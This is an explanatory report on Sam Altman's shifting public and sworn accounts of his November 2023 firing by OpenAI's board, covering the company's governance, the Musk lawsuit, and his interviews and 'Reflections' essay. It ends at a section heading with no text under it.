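# Sam Altman's Accounts of His 2023 Firing from OpenAI

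## The firing, the return and the evidence that came later

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him had lost their seats. Altman has since described the episode in interviews, in an essay on his blog, to The New Yorker and, in May 2026, to a federal jury under oath. Former directors and executives have given their own accounts, some under oath, which do not always match his. The two sides agree on a good deal, including how OpenAI worked in 2023 and why four directors could remove him over a video call.

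### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The research turned out to need far more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI restructured to take money from investors while the nonprofit kept control.

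The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned a company that controlled two others. One was a holding company in which employees and investors had stakes. The other was OpenAI Global, LLC, the business itself, which capped the profits its investors could take. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global and Microsoft owned a minority. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, by the count in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and for all that money it had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors had a claim on profits. The directors had the power to hire and fire, and they owed their duty to the mission. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025 with a new for-profit company, in which the nonprofit took a 26 percent stake and Microsoft 27 percent.)

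Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three had co-founded OpenAI and worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

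OpenAI's bylaws, dating from January 2016, allowed a majority of the directors to remove any director or dismiss the chief executive by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were four of the six directors, the smallest possible majority, so all four had to agree to the firing. Three other directors, the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, had resigned before then. If all three had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would not have been a majority.

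### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Altman spoke on stage as OpenAI's chief executive at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. The order of events after that is not in dispute.

- Friday 17 November: around noon in California the board told Altman of his removal on a Google Meet call, minutes before it took effect. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call soon afterwards. The board then announced the firing and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.
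- Saturday 18 November: the directors were already discussing whether Altman might come back.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board put Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft gave Altman and Brockman jobs in a new AI research team. At OpenAI, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of the signatories, and he apologised in public for his part in the firing.
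- Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November: the parties agreed that Altman would return under a new board, with Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, in the chair, alongside the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay on. News of the agreement came out on the 21st in California; accounts usually date the return to the 22nd.

Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The dates are much better established than what each side asked for and conceded in the talks.

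The board gave a short public explanation in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023). The directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They also thanked him for his contributions to founding and building the company. The statement announced Brockman's removal as chair, though he was to keep his job and report to the new chief executive. Its list of directors did not include him.

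The board's statement contained no example of anything Altman had withheld or misstated, no date, and no indication of how long the review had lasted or who had carried it out. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the next morning, led with the claim that Altman had not been consistently candid, which remains the board's only official reason for firing him. That accusation is hard to test or answer because it could describe a chief executive who hides a large fraud from his directors or one who forgets to mention a product launch. An internal memo that Axios obtained at the time ruled out "malfeasance" as the cause, which narrowed the possibilities somewhat, but outsiders got nothing more specific until later.

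### What has come out since

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the outside review, which was the first formal inquiry. The review ended in March 2024 and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report. Altman rejoined the board that month. In May 2024 Toner gave a public account of the directors' reasons and made specific allegations about what Altman had kept from them.

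Altman published his fullest written account, the blog essay "Reflections", in January 2025, after Toner had given her account and before any of the sworn evidence. In it he calls the episode a failure of governance. Bloomberg Businessweek ran a long interview with him by Josh Tyrangiel the same month. The depositions, which are sworn testimony given before a trial, began in October 2025. In April 2026, within weeks of the trial's start, The New Yorker published an investigation that drew on a dossier of about 70 pages. Sutskever and others had compiled it for the board before the firing from internal messages and documents.

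When Altman wrote his account in January 2025, he was responding to a one-line statement, one former director and much press reporting. By the time he testified in May 2026, other people had testified about the same events and a magazine had described the dossier. If his account changed between those dates, he may have remembered more, or he may have had more to respond to. A statement he made early and never had to change is somewhat more credible for that reason.

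### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence exists because Elon Musk sued OpenAI over a different matter. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018, after the other founders had refused him control. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, then took the dispute to federal court that August. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) summarised his complaint as an allegation that Altman and Brockman had gone behind his back to turn a charity towards making money.

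In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) said that Musk's original pleading had 26 claims and that four remained against OpenAI and its executives: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk dropped both fraud claims, with the judge's permission, days before jury selection. He still alleged that the defendants had diverted a charity's assets from the purpose for which donors gave them (breach of charitable trust) and had kept gains they had no right to (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

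Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, the for-profit business dismantled, and money paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. Michigan Public put the sum at up to $150 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) put it at $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions, that he had himself supported a for-profit arm, and that he was using the courts against a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

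The trial opened in Oakland in the last week of April 2026 and ran for three weeks. The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and unanimously found before 10:30 that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Because the jury was advisory, the decision formally belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately adopted the verdict, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

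The jurors heard testimony about the events of November 2023, among other things, but they never decided the substance of Musk's case, let alone anything about the firing. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which concerned what Musk knew and when he knew it. He sued in 2024 and had three years in which to do so, so the knowledge that defeated his case dated from 2021 or earlier, more than two years before the board fired Altman. Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled whether Altman was honest with the board, because a jury can decide whether a charity's money was misused without deciding that question.

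The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of the board's charge nor supports it. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors were not asked to decide that. Musk was right that they had not decided his central allegation, but he went on to write as if this unproven allegation were fact.

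It is uncertain whether the case will return. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that the next step was "appeal", and Musk announced on X that he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder reported in its headline that he was already appealing, but its article covers only the announcement, and the coverage from May to July 2026 doesn't establish whether he filed. The advisory jury could complicate any appeal. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, explains that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal judges would presumably review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision.

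Other parts of the dispute are unresolved. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior judge from Alabama, to mediate Musk's antitrust claims and every other claim without a final judgment. Nine days later Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could get the antitrust claims heard, though they noted the judge's scepticism. These claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, so they are unlikely to produce a ruling on what Altman told his board.

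### How much each kind of source can bear

With no court ruling to lean on, a reader has to weigh the accounts directly, and they are of very different kinds.

"Reflections" is a prepared essay. Altman chose the subject, the words and the timing, and nobody could interrupt to ask what he meant. The essay is excellent evidence of the position he wanted on record, but readers can learn little from it about anything he preferred to leave out. An omission also proves little, because he had no duty to cover everything in a blog post.

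An interviewer picks at least some of the questions and can press the speaker on a vague answer. People also say things aloud that they would cut from a draft. But the interviewer may not know enough to object, editors trim the result, and there is no legal penalty for a false answer.

Lying under oath carries a legal penalty, and witnesses face questions from opposing lawyers who have read the documents. This makes sworn testimony the most demanding setting in which Altman has spoken about the firing. But witnesses generally answer only what the lawyers ask. They were also describing, in 2025 and 2026, conversations from 2023 or before, and "I don't recall" is almost impossible to disprove. Altman was a defendant whose job was at stake, and the former directors had an interest in justifying their decision to fire him.

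An email or chat message from 2023 doesn't rely on later memory, and its writer didn't yet know how events would turn out. It should usually be more reliable than anyone's later recollection about what one person told another on a given day. Documents from the time can still mislead, though. The board's statement gives a conclusion without the reasons. Sutskever and his colleagues selected the messages in his dossier to show the board a pattern, and a selection made for that purpose will tend to omit evidence that doesn't fit.

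Much of the press coverage includes anonymous recollections, which are the hardest evidence to use. The reporter knows who is speaking and may have checked the story with others, but readers cannot tell whether the source witnessed the events, has a grudge or owns shares in the company. Such a recollection can add useful detail if it matches a dated document or a named witness's account, but if it is the only evidence against a denial from Altman, the point remains open.

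## What Altman said in interviews from late 2023 through 2024

In the year after the firing, Altman spoke about it often and was quite open about how it had felt. He said much less about the board's charge that he was "not consistently candid". For the first few months, he explained that he didn't want to interfere with the outside review, but his answers hardly changed after it ended in March 2024.

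### "Real misunderstandings"

Altman's first substantial statement was a message to OpenAI's staff on 29 November 2023, the day he formally resumed as chief executive. It appeared on the company's website with a message from Taylor. Altman mostly thanked people. He wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and held "zero ill will" towards him, and he thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for working with him on a solution. He told staff that his executives were clearly ready to run the company without him. He also wrote that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee, which was true only because the people who had resigned came back (he welcomed three returning researchers in the same message). He didn't explain why the board had fired him, but he said the new directors would oversee a review.

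In a thread on X the same afternoon, Altman (2023) went slightly further, writing that there had clearly been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board", though he gave no examples. He said it was important for him to learn from the experience, and he welcomed the review. He was much more specific in defending D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs its own chatbot service, Poe. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about the possible conflict of interest, had stepped out of decisions where appropriate and had even offered to leave the board.

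Altman's mild word "misunderstandings" was in effect a reply to the board. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour, which is one person's fault, whereas both sides in a misunderstanding may have been honest. Without an example, outsiders could not judge which description was more accurate.

The technology site The Verge interviewed Altman by phone that day, with Murati also answering. Western Balkans University's *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”* reposts the full text under a different headline. The interviewer first asked why Altman thought the board had fired him. He said he welcomed the independent review that would take place and was "looking forward to learning more". Asked why the board said it had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the board. When the interviewer asked what the misunderstandings were, he said he didn't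 feel ready to talk about them and wanted the review to run its course. Murati said "We don't know" and suggested asking Sutskever. Asked whether OpenAI would change its approach to safety, she said the episode had nothing to do with safety.

PC Gamer correctly noted that roughly the first five questions were all about why Altman was fired and that he dodged every one. His reason for doing so was fair at the time. Lawyers were about to interview the people involved, and a chief executive who gave his own version first could have influenced what his employees told them. He also said he expected that he would one day be "very happy to talk about what happened here, but not now".

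Altman said OpenAI's governance "had a problem" and asked for patience while the new board worked on it. When last asked about lessons, he said he had no neat one yet. A few moments after hanging up, he called back to say he had learned that the company could function without him. He had told his staff much the same thing that day, and he repeated it in January.

### December: shock and a blessing in disguise

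Time's *CEO of the Year* (2023), a profile from early December, quotes Altman calling the episode a "10-out-of-10 crazy thing". It reports that he spent a few hours over Thanksgiving with one of the directors who had fired him. He did not say whether they discussed the reasons for the firing.

On 7 December the comedian Trevor Noah released an episode of his podcast *What Now?* with Altman as the guest. When Noah asked where he had been when he got the news, Altman said he took the call in his hotel room with no idea what it was about, and never got to watch any of the Grand Prix (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Tangermann's *OpenAI Chaos* quotes him as saying the experience "felt like a dream". His phone received so many messages that its messaging app stopped working for a while, then delivered texts late and marked everything as read. Some came from people who wanted to join him in whatever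 he did next, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Opens Up About His Painful Firing From OpenAI*.

Noah asked Altman to remember how being fired felt, since his technology would put many other people out of work. Altman replied that early on the Saturday morning, unable to sleep, he had written himself a note. In it, as quoted by Fortune, he asked what he could learn that would help him when other people "blame me like I'm blaming the board right now". This is a rare admission that he had blamed the directors, whom he had only thanked in public. He told Noah he was still a little in shock, and that the empathy he had gained was "a blessing in disguise", though gaining it had been painful.

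At an event that Time held the same month, Altman explained the firing by saying that as superintelligence gets closer, everybody involved "gets more stressed and more anxious". He described the firing as extremely painful for him but great for OpenAI, which he said had never been more unified. Stress might help explain why four directors acted so abruptly, but it doesn't settle whether Altman had kept things from them.

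### Davos, January 2024

Altman discussed the firing at least twice at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, while the review was still open. The first time was in a conversation with Brad Stone of Bloomberg, covered by Pringle (2024) in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. In the spring of 2023, Altman had offered the board's power to fire him as a reassurance about OpenAI, and the board had since used that power. He told Stone that he had been "super confused, super caught off-guard", but accepted that this was the structure. "The board did have all of the power there," he said. He said he started thinking about other work, until some directors called the next morning.

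Altman spoke warmly about the employees' letter, pointing out that staff who carried out the threat would have destroyed the value of their own shares. When Stone kept asking, Altman questioned whether people really wanted to spend the time on "the soap opera" when they could be talking about artificial general intelligence. He seemed tired of the subject, and in that exchange he didn't mention the review as his reason for wanting to move on.

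On 18 January 2024, at the end of a panel, Fareed Zakaria of CNN asked Altman what he had learned from the scandal. Altman said he was "trying to think what I can say", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He then said that OpenAI had known its board was too small and short of experience, but that in such a wild year "we sort of just neglected it" (Chan and Keaten, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*). He also described the strain of working on powerful AI, saying that each step closer to it adds "10 crazy points" to everybody's character. He said the best thing he had learned was how strong his team was and that the company would be fine without him.

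Altman said "we", so he accepted a share of the blame for neglecting to fill empty board seats, but the board had accused him of something very different. Two months later, he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman another reason for the empty seats, saying that after several directors left "we couldn't agree on who to add". If the board was disagreeing about new members, it was not neglecting the problem. Both accounts may have been true at different points in 2023, but the second suggests a dispute that the first leaves out.

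### The Fridman interview, March 2024

In a podcast episode released in March 2024, Lex Fridman gave the firing far more time than anyone had before. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, which records the full conversation, shows that the firing took up most of the first 24 minutes and that Altman came back to it more than an hour later. The two men seem to have talked after the review closed, since Altman mentioned that OpenAI had already added members to the new board.

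Fridman first asked Altman to go through the events. Altman called them "the most painful professional experience of my life", and also chaotic, shameful and upsetting. He said there had been good things too, mainly the messages from friends and colleagues, which he compared to hearing his own eulogy. At times he had thought the episode would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. But he was glad it had happened early, because he had always expected something explosive on the way to artificial general intelligence, and he said OpenAI was now more resilient.

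He then described a low period that he had not mentioned in earlier interviews. For a month, "maybe 45 days", he had been in a "fugue state", drifting through the days and feeling very down. He had wanted to crawl into a cave and recover, but he still had to run the company. Forty-five days from his return runs to early January, so the period included both Noah's podcast and the Time event. He had told those audiences that the experience was painful, but also that it was a blessing in disguise and great for OpenAI. In those December interviews, he evidently presented himself as more composed than he was.

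His memory of his own anger also softened a little. He told Fridman that, apart from one moment on the Sunday night when the board appointed Shear, he would not describe his emotions that weekend as anger or hate. Yet he had told The Verge that he was "hurt and angry" on the Saturday, and the Davos audience that he was "very pissed". Earlier in the Fridman interview, he recalled a short spell of "confusion and rage" on the Friday. These differences are minor, but they show that his account was already changing four months after the firing.

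Fridman came closest to asking about the board's reasons for the firing when he asked how deep and rigorous its deliberations had been. Altman said only that the directors were well-meaning people on the whole, and that people under stress and time pressure make "suboptimal decisions". He neither disputed nor accepted their claim to have reviewed the matter carefully. He said more about the board's structure, complaining that a nonprofit's directors answer only to themselves.

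He was more direct about the popular theory that Sutskever had seen a frightening breakthrough inside OpenAI and acted on it. In November Altman had refused to comment to The Verge on a related leak about a research project known as Q*, but he now told Fridman that Sutskever "has not seen AGI" and that nobody at OpenAI had. He praised how seriously Sutskever took safety, said he hoped they would work together for the rest of his career, and declined to explain Sutskever's long public silence. His denial did not address the board's official reason for firing him.

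Altman called the episode "a perfect storm of weirdness" and a preview of what would happen as the stakes rose. When Fridman asked whether it had made him more hesitant to trust people, Altman said yes. He considered himself an extremely trusting person who had always accepted getting "a little bit screwed" now and then so that he could live with his guard down. He said the shock had changed that, and he disliked the change. This is a believable account of how someone feels after colleagues remove him without warning. But it concerns his trust in other people, while the board's complaint was that the directors could no longer rely on what he told them.

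A minute or so later he made the remark that comes closest to self-criticism. He said one could "make all kinds of comments" about the directors, how far he should have trusted them, and how he should have done things differently. He immediately added that Fridman would have to give him a very good grade for the team he had built. He allowed that people could criticise how he had handled the board, but didn't say what the criticism would be or whether he agreed with it. Fridman didn't follow up and moved on to Musk's lawsuit.

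Altman made a more substantial concession near the end, when Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that artificial general intelligence would bring. Altman said no single person should have total control of it, and then raised the firing unprompted. He had at first accepted the decision as the will of the board, though he thought it was a bad one, and had later fought it. He said he could defend that, but that the board had the legal ability to fire him and "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure. He said it was now harder for him to look someone in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

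In January Altman had told Stone that the board had all the power, but by March he admitted that this had turned out not to be true. The admission deserves more weight than most of what he said that year, because he volunteered it and it weakened an assurance he had given the public about himself.

Neither passage includes the words "not consistently candid." Fridman is partly responsible for this, because he never asked Altman about the charge. But the review was over, and Altman had given no other reason for waiting.

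### The All-In podcast and the reply to Toner

On 10 May 2024 the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, a group of technology investors, asked Altman what had happened. Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* is machine-generated and has many errors, but the meaning is clear enough. Altman retold the phone call, the hours of confusion in the hotel room and the flight home. One host asked about a culture clash between directors from the nonprofit world and those with start-up experience. Altman said that not all the directors were his favourite people and that he strongly disagreed with their decisions, but that he had never doubted their integrity or their commitment to safe AI.

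Another host then came close to the actual accusation. He listed Altman's outside deals, suggested that the directors had stopped trusting him because they couldn't tell which opportunities belonged to OpenAI and which to him, and asked if that was what happened. Altman replied that any device or chip company would be an OpenAI project, with OpenAI holding the equity. He granted that outsiders might not see it that way, because he hadn't announced anything, and said he wished he had taken shares in OpenAI so that people would stop speculating about his motives. His answer addressed public suspicion in May 2024, but he didn't say whether the directors had distrusted him in November 2023, or why. After he left, one host said that there had clearly been some sort of culture clash and that they didn't really know more than that.

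Eighteen days later, Toner made it much harder to speak only in general terms. She had also waited. In a post about her appearance on *The TED AI Show*, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, she called it her first long interview since the investigation closed. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. For example, she said the directors had learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She also accused him of concealing his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and lying to other directors to try to push her off the board.

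Altman answered on 30 May, by video link to the United Nations' AI for Good conference in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, repeated the ChatGPT claim and asked whether it was accurate. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. He also said that she genuinely cared about a good outcome, that he wished her well, and that he didn't want to get into a "line-by-line refutation". Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) contains the whole reply.

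He then gave a partial answer anyway, saying OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and hadn't expected the response. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. The company had long since finished training GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually. He said OpenAI had "of course" talked a lot with the board about a release plan. Thompson asked if he was going to leave it there, and Altman said he thought so.

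SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* reported the disagreement and the refusal but left out his remark about a release plan, so its readers would have thought he said nothing more. Even that remark didn't deny Toner's claim that nobody told the board about ChatGPT in advance. A company can discuss a general release plan with its directors and still launch a particular product without telling them, and it isn't clear from his words whether the plan he meant covered ChatGPT or only GPT-4. He never said that the board knew, and he didn't address her other examples.

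Altman may have held back because Musk's lawsuit was already under way and a public argument with a former director could have produced material for it. But he didn't cite the lawsuit, and he could no longer cite the review. The Geneva interview was the only one from this period in which he replied to a specific allegation about what he had told the board, and he did so because Thompson asked him about it by name.

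About ten months after the firing, Altman again discussed how it had affected him, in an interview reported by Shibu in *'A Real Growing Up Moment For Me'*. He called it a "crazy traumatic thing to go through", made worse by being so public, and said it had taught him gratitude and the value of a sense of duty.

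## The January 2025 essay "Reflections" and the Bloomberg interview

On Sunday 5 January 2025, Altman published "Reflections" on his blog and Bloomberg Businessweek released Tyrangiel's interview with him. He discusses the firing in both, but he swears about the directors who fired him in the interview and is courteous about them in the essay.

### The passage on the firing

Altman wrote *Reflections* to mark ChatGPT's second birthday, and most of it covers OpenAI's obscure early years, its sudden growth and its plans for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Before he gets to the firing, he spends several paragraphs on how messy it is to build a company quickly, and remarks that "conflicts and misunderstanding abound". This prepares the reader to see the firing as one more accident of fast growth. He introduces it with a joke about the sort of Friday "when seven things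 go badly wrong by 1 pm", then writes that on one particular Friday the main thing to go wrong was that he "got fired by surprise on a video call".

Altman adds that the board published a blog post right after the call. He is right on both points, which concern how the board fired him. The post gave the board's reason, that he was "not consistently candid". *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported this the same afternoon. Altman doesn't mention what the post said. He instead describes where he was, a hotel room in Las Vegas, and how it felt, "like a dream gone wrong", which is close to what he had told Trevor Noah a year earlier.

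He then writes that the "fog of war" was the strangest part of a few crazy days, and that none of them could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why". This is a fair description of that weekend, since the board's statement gave no examples and even Murati, whom the directors had just promoted, later said she didn't know why they had acted.

But when Altman wrote this in January 2025, Toner had already given her reasons in public, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) had reported the previous May, and Altman had replied that he disagreed with her. His sentence is still defensible, because it is in the past tense and an answer he heard but didn't accept may not count as "satisfactory", but a reader new to the story would probably conclude that nobody ever found out why he was fired. Altman had also taken part in the conversations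 the board was complaining about, so he knew more than most of the people he includes in "us".

### "A big failure of governance"

Altman writes that the whole event was, in his opinion, "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

Governance, meaning a board's supervision of the people who run a company, can fail in several ways. Directors may fire a chief executive in a hurry and be unable to explain why. A chief executive may keep things from the directors, who can't supervise what they don't know about. Or the structure itself may be faulty. In March 2024, Altman had used almost the same phrase with Fridman to describe a specific problem, which was that the board had the legal power to fire him but that power hadn't worked in practice. In the essay he calls "the whole event" a failure of governance without saying which kind he means, so Toner could have agreed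 with the sentence as it stands.

The second half of the sentence matters more. Altman calls the directors well-meaning, and by adding "myself included" he both accepts a share of the blame and counts himself among those who meant well. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, and if everybody had good intentions, a reader would naturally infer that nobody deliberately misled anybody. That seems to rule out the most serious version of the charge, although Altman has neither mentioned nor denied it. A milder version is still possible, since a well-meaning person can fail to keep his directors informed.

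It is also unclear whether he is including himself as the chief executive whom the board accused or, as he did at Davos, as one of the directors who had neglected to fill the board's empty seats.

Altman also says that he "certainly" wishes he had done things differently, and that he would like to believe he is now a better and more thoughtful leader. This goes somewhat further than the Fridman interview, in which he only allowed that people could comment on how he should have acted. Here he expresses regret himself, though he still doesn't name anything he regrets. He was more specific in an April 2026 blog post, saying he was not proud of his fear of conflict or of how he had behaved in confrontations with the previous board, as Kotova reported for the news site Oninvest.

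Altman writes that the episode taught him the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". Since he learned this from the firing, he presumably thinks the old board fell short. In Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, Mark Sullivan writes that Altman accepts responsibility but also implies that the former directors lacked the perspective to govern such a company. Altman therefore shares the blame less evenly than he first appears to, because he describes what the board lacked and says nothing comparable about himself. He adds that good governance requires "a lot of trust and credibility" but doesn't say whose, and the directors would have said that he was the one who lacked them.

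### The thanks and the footnote

Altman's "biggest takeaway" is gratitude. He thanks OpenAI's employees, its partners and customers, the friends who helped during the crisis and the people who showed they cared about him. He had thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley by name in November 2023, but the essay does not name them or Sutskever. Altman then describes how well the company has done since, with weekly users up from about 100 million to more than 300 million.

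A footnote to the thanks is mostly about Ron Conway, a veteran technology investor, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. At about 350 words, it is more than twice as long as the three paragraphs in which Altman describes and assesses the firing. He writes that he is "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help", and that they worked around the clock for days and used their "vast networks for everything needed". He adds that they "stopped me from making several mistakes and made none themselves". These averted mistakes are the only ones the essay attributes to Altman in particular.

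He doesn't say what they were, but one was probably a new company. *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) recounts that Altman's first reaction to the firing was to plan another AI venture, which he and Brockman would pitch to investors, and that Chesky and Conway helped talk him out of it. Chesky told him he should be willing to fight back "at least a little more". Chesky, who was also a friend of Shear, helped broker the conversations that led to Altman's return. Fast Company Middle East suggests that Chesky and Conway may also have helped rally employees and investors against the board, but this is a guess based on the footnote's wording.

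Altman calls the episode a failure of governance. The two people he thanks most warmly, Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, were not on OpenAI's board, and they helped him overturn a decision that the board had the legal power to make. He may well think that this saved the company, but he doesn't discuss whether it was good governance.

### What Altman left out

Neither the phrase "not consistently candid" nor any paraphrase of it appears in the essay. Altman writes that he was fired suddenly, in public and on a video call, but he does not mention that the directors had accused him of anything. He also does not describe any specific thing he did before the firing or during the negotiations.

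The third omission is harder to understand. Altman never mentions the outside review, though he had spent months telling interviewers to wait for it. It had ended ten months earlier with the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and it was the best evidence in his favour. He may have left it out because he could hardly cite it without explaining what the lawyers had been reviewing. The review was also not entirely flattering. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) emphasised in its headline the "loss of trust" that had led to the firing.

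Omissions from a blog post prove little by themselves. But Altman had already discussed the board's charge with Tyrangiel, so he can't have thought the subject was too sensitive to raise or that his lawyers would never allow it.

### How the interview came about

Altman closes the essay by thanking Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this" and adds that he wishes they had had a lot more time. Tyrangiel's questions may have set him thinking, but Altman's side initiated the interview. In a newsletter about the making of the cover story, Tyrangiel told Bloomberg Businessweek (2025) that he had heard from Altman's "people" that Altman was interested in "setting the record straight on some things". They asked if he would come out for a couple of hours, and he ended up spending two consecutive days with Altman in San Francisco.

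Tyrangiel gave the same account on Bloomberg's podcast *The Big Take* (2025), whose host said the invitation had come from OpenAI. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI's public relations team suggested that Altman might look back over two years and "clarify a few things". OpenAI therefore took the initiative in having Altman revisit the firing, and both pieces were part of an effort to correct the public account of it. Many long interviews with executives begin this way, and there is nothing improper in it.

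Tyrangiel described Altman as "very shrewd" about audiences. Before an earlier television special with Oprah Winfrey, Altman had asked who would be watching and then pitched his answers to viewers who knew almost nothing about AI. He adjusted again for Bloomberg's readers. Tyrangiel also said that the published conversation was long and that little had been cut, which makes it less likely that the editing distorted Altman's answers.

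Tyrangiel had expected the firing to be an uncomfortable subject, but Altman was eager to talk about it and still visibly angry. "He's really pissed," Tyrangiel said, and he thought Altman wasn't trying to hide it.

### "Their mess"

When Tyrangiel asked Altman if the firing had traumatised him, he said it had. Adrenaline and his colleagues' support had carried him through the crisis, he said, but the aftermath was harder. The people who "really fucked me and fucked the company were gone", as Futurism quotes him, and he had to "clean up their mess". He was walking through his house alone on dark December evenings, depressed and tired, and it all felt "so unfair". He had described the same period to Fridman as a fugue state, but hadn't blamed the directors for it in that interview.

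The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced long extracts from the interview in *OpenAI #10*. In them, Altman said that things got worse every day, with "another government investigation, another old board member leaking fake news to the press". Altman didn't identify the board member or the story. He also called it "real deception" that the board appointed Shear while, by his account, telling him that he was coming back.

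Unlike Fridman, Tyrangiel asked Altman directly what the board had meant by its phrase about candour. Altman disputed what people said about ChatGPT's launch and the start-up fund, and denied having been "sneaky". He conceded only that, because the company was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". This may be closer to the directors' complaint than he intended, since they also believed they lacked the full picture, although they held him responsible rather than the company's speed.

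In the interview, Altman also gave specific regrets that are missing from the essay. He said directors had been unhappy with the way he tried to get some of them off the board ("Lesson learned on that"), and that he wished he hadn't made his return conditional on the whole board quitting. These may be what he had in mind when he wrote in the essay that he wished he had done things differently.

Tyrangiel put his own theory to Altman and repeated it on the podcast. He thought that the directors were purists who believed in the nonprofit, that a nonprofit could never raise enough money to compete, and that the conflict was therefore "doomed to happen" from the day the founders chose that structure. Altman similarly said in the interview that parts of the original conception, including the structure, "didn't work at all". The theory supports Altman's view of the firing as a failure of governance,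 and it plausibly explains why the two sides were at odds. But Tyrangiel himself called it a hunch. It also leaves out the board's stated reason, which was that Altman had not been open with his directors, and the structure could have been unworkable whether or not that was true.

Tyrangiel also said on the podcast that Altman had "the clearest understanding" of the firing among people who weren't on the board. This is hard to reconcile with the "fog of war" in the essay, unless Altman had come to understand the events better by the time he and Tyrangiel met.

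### Whether the essay and the interview conflict

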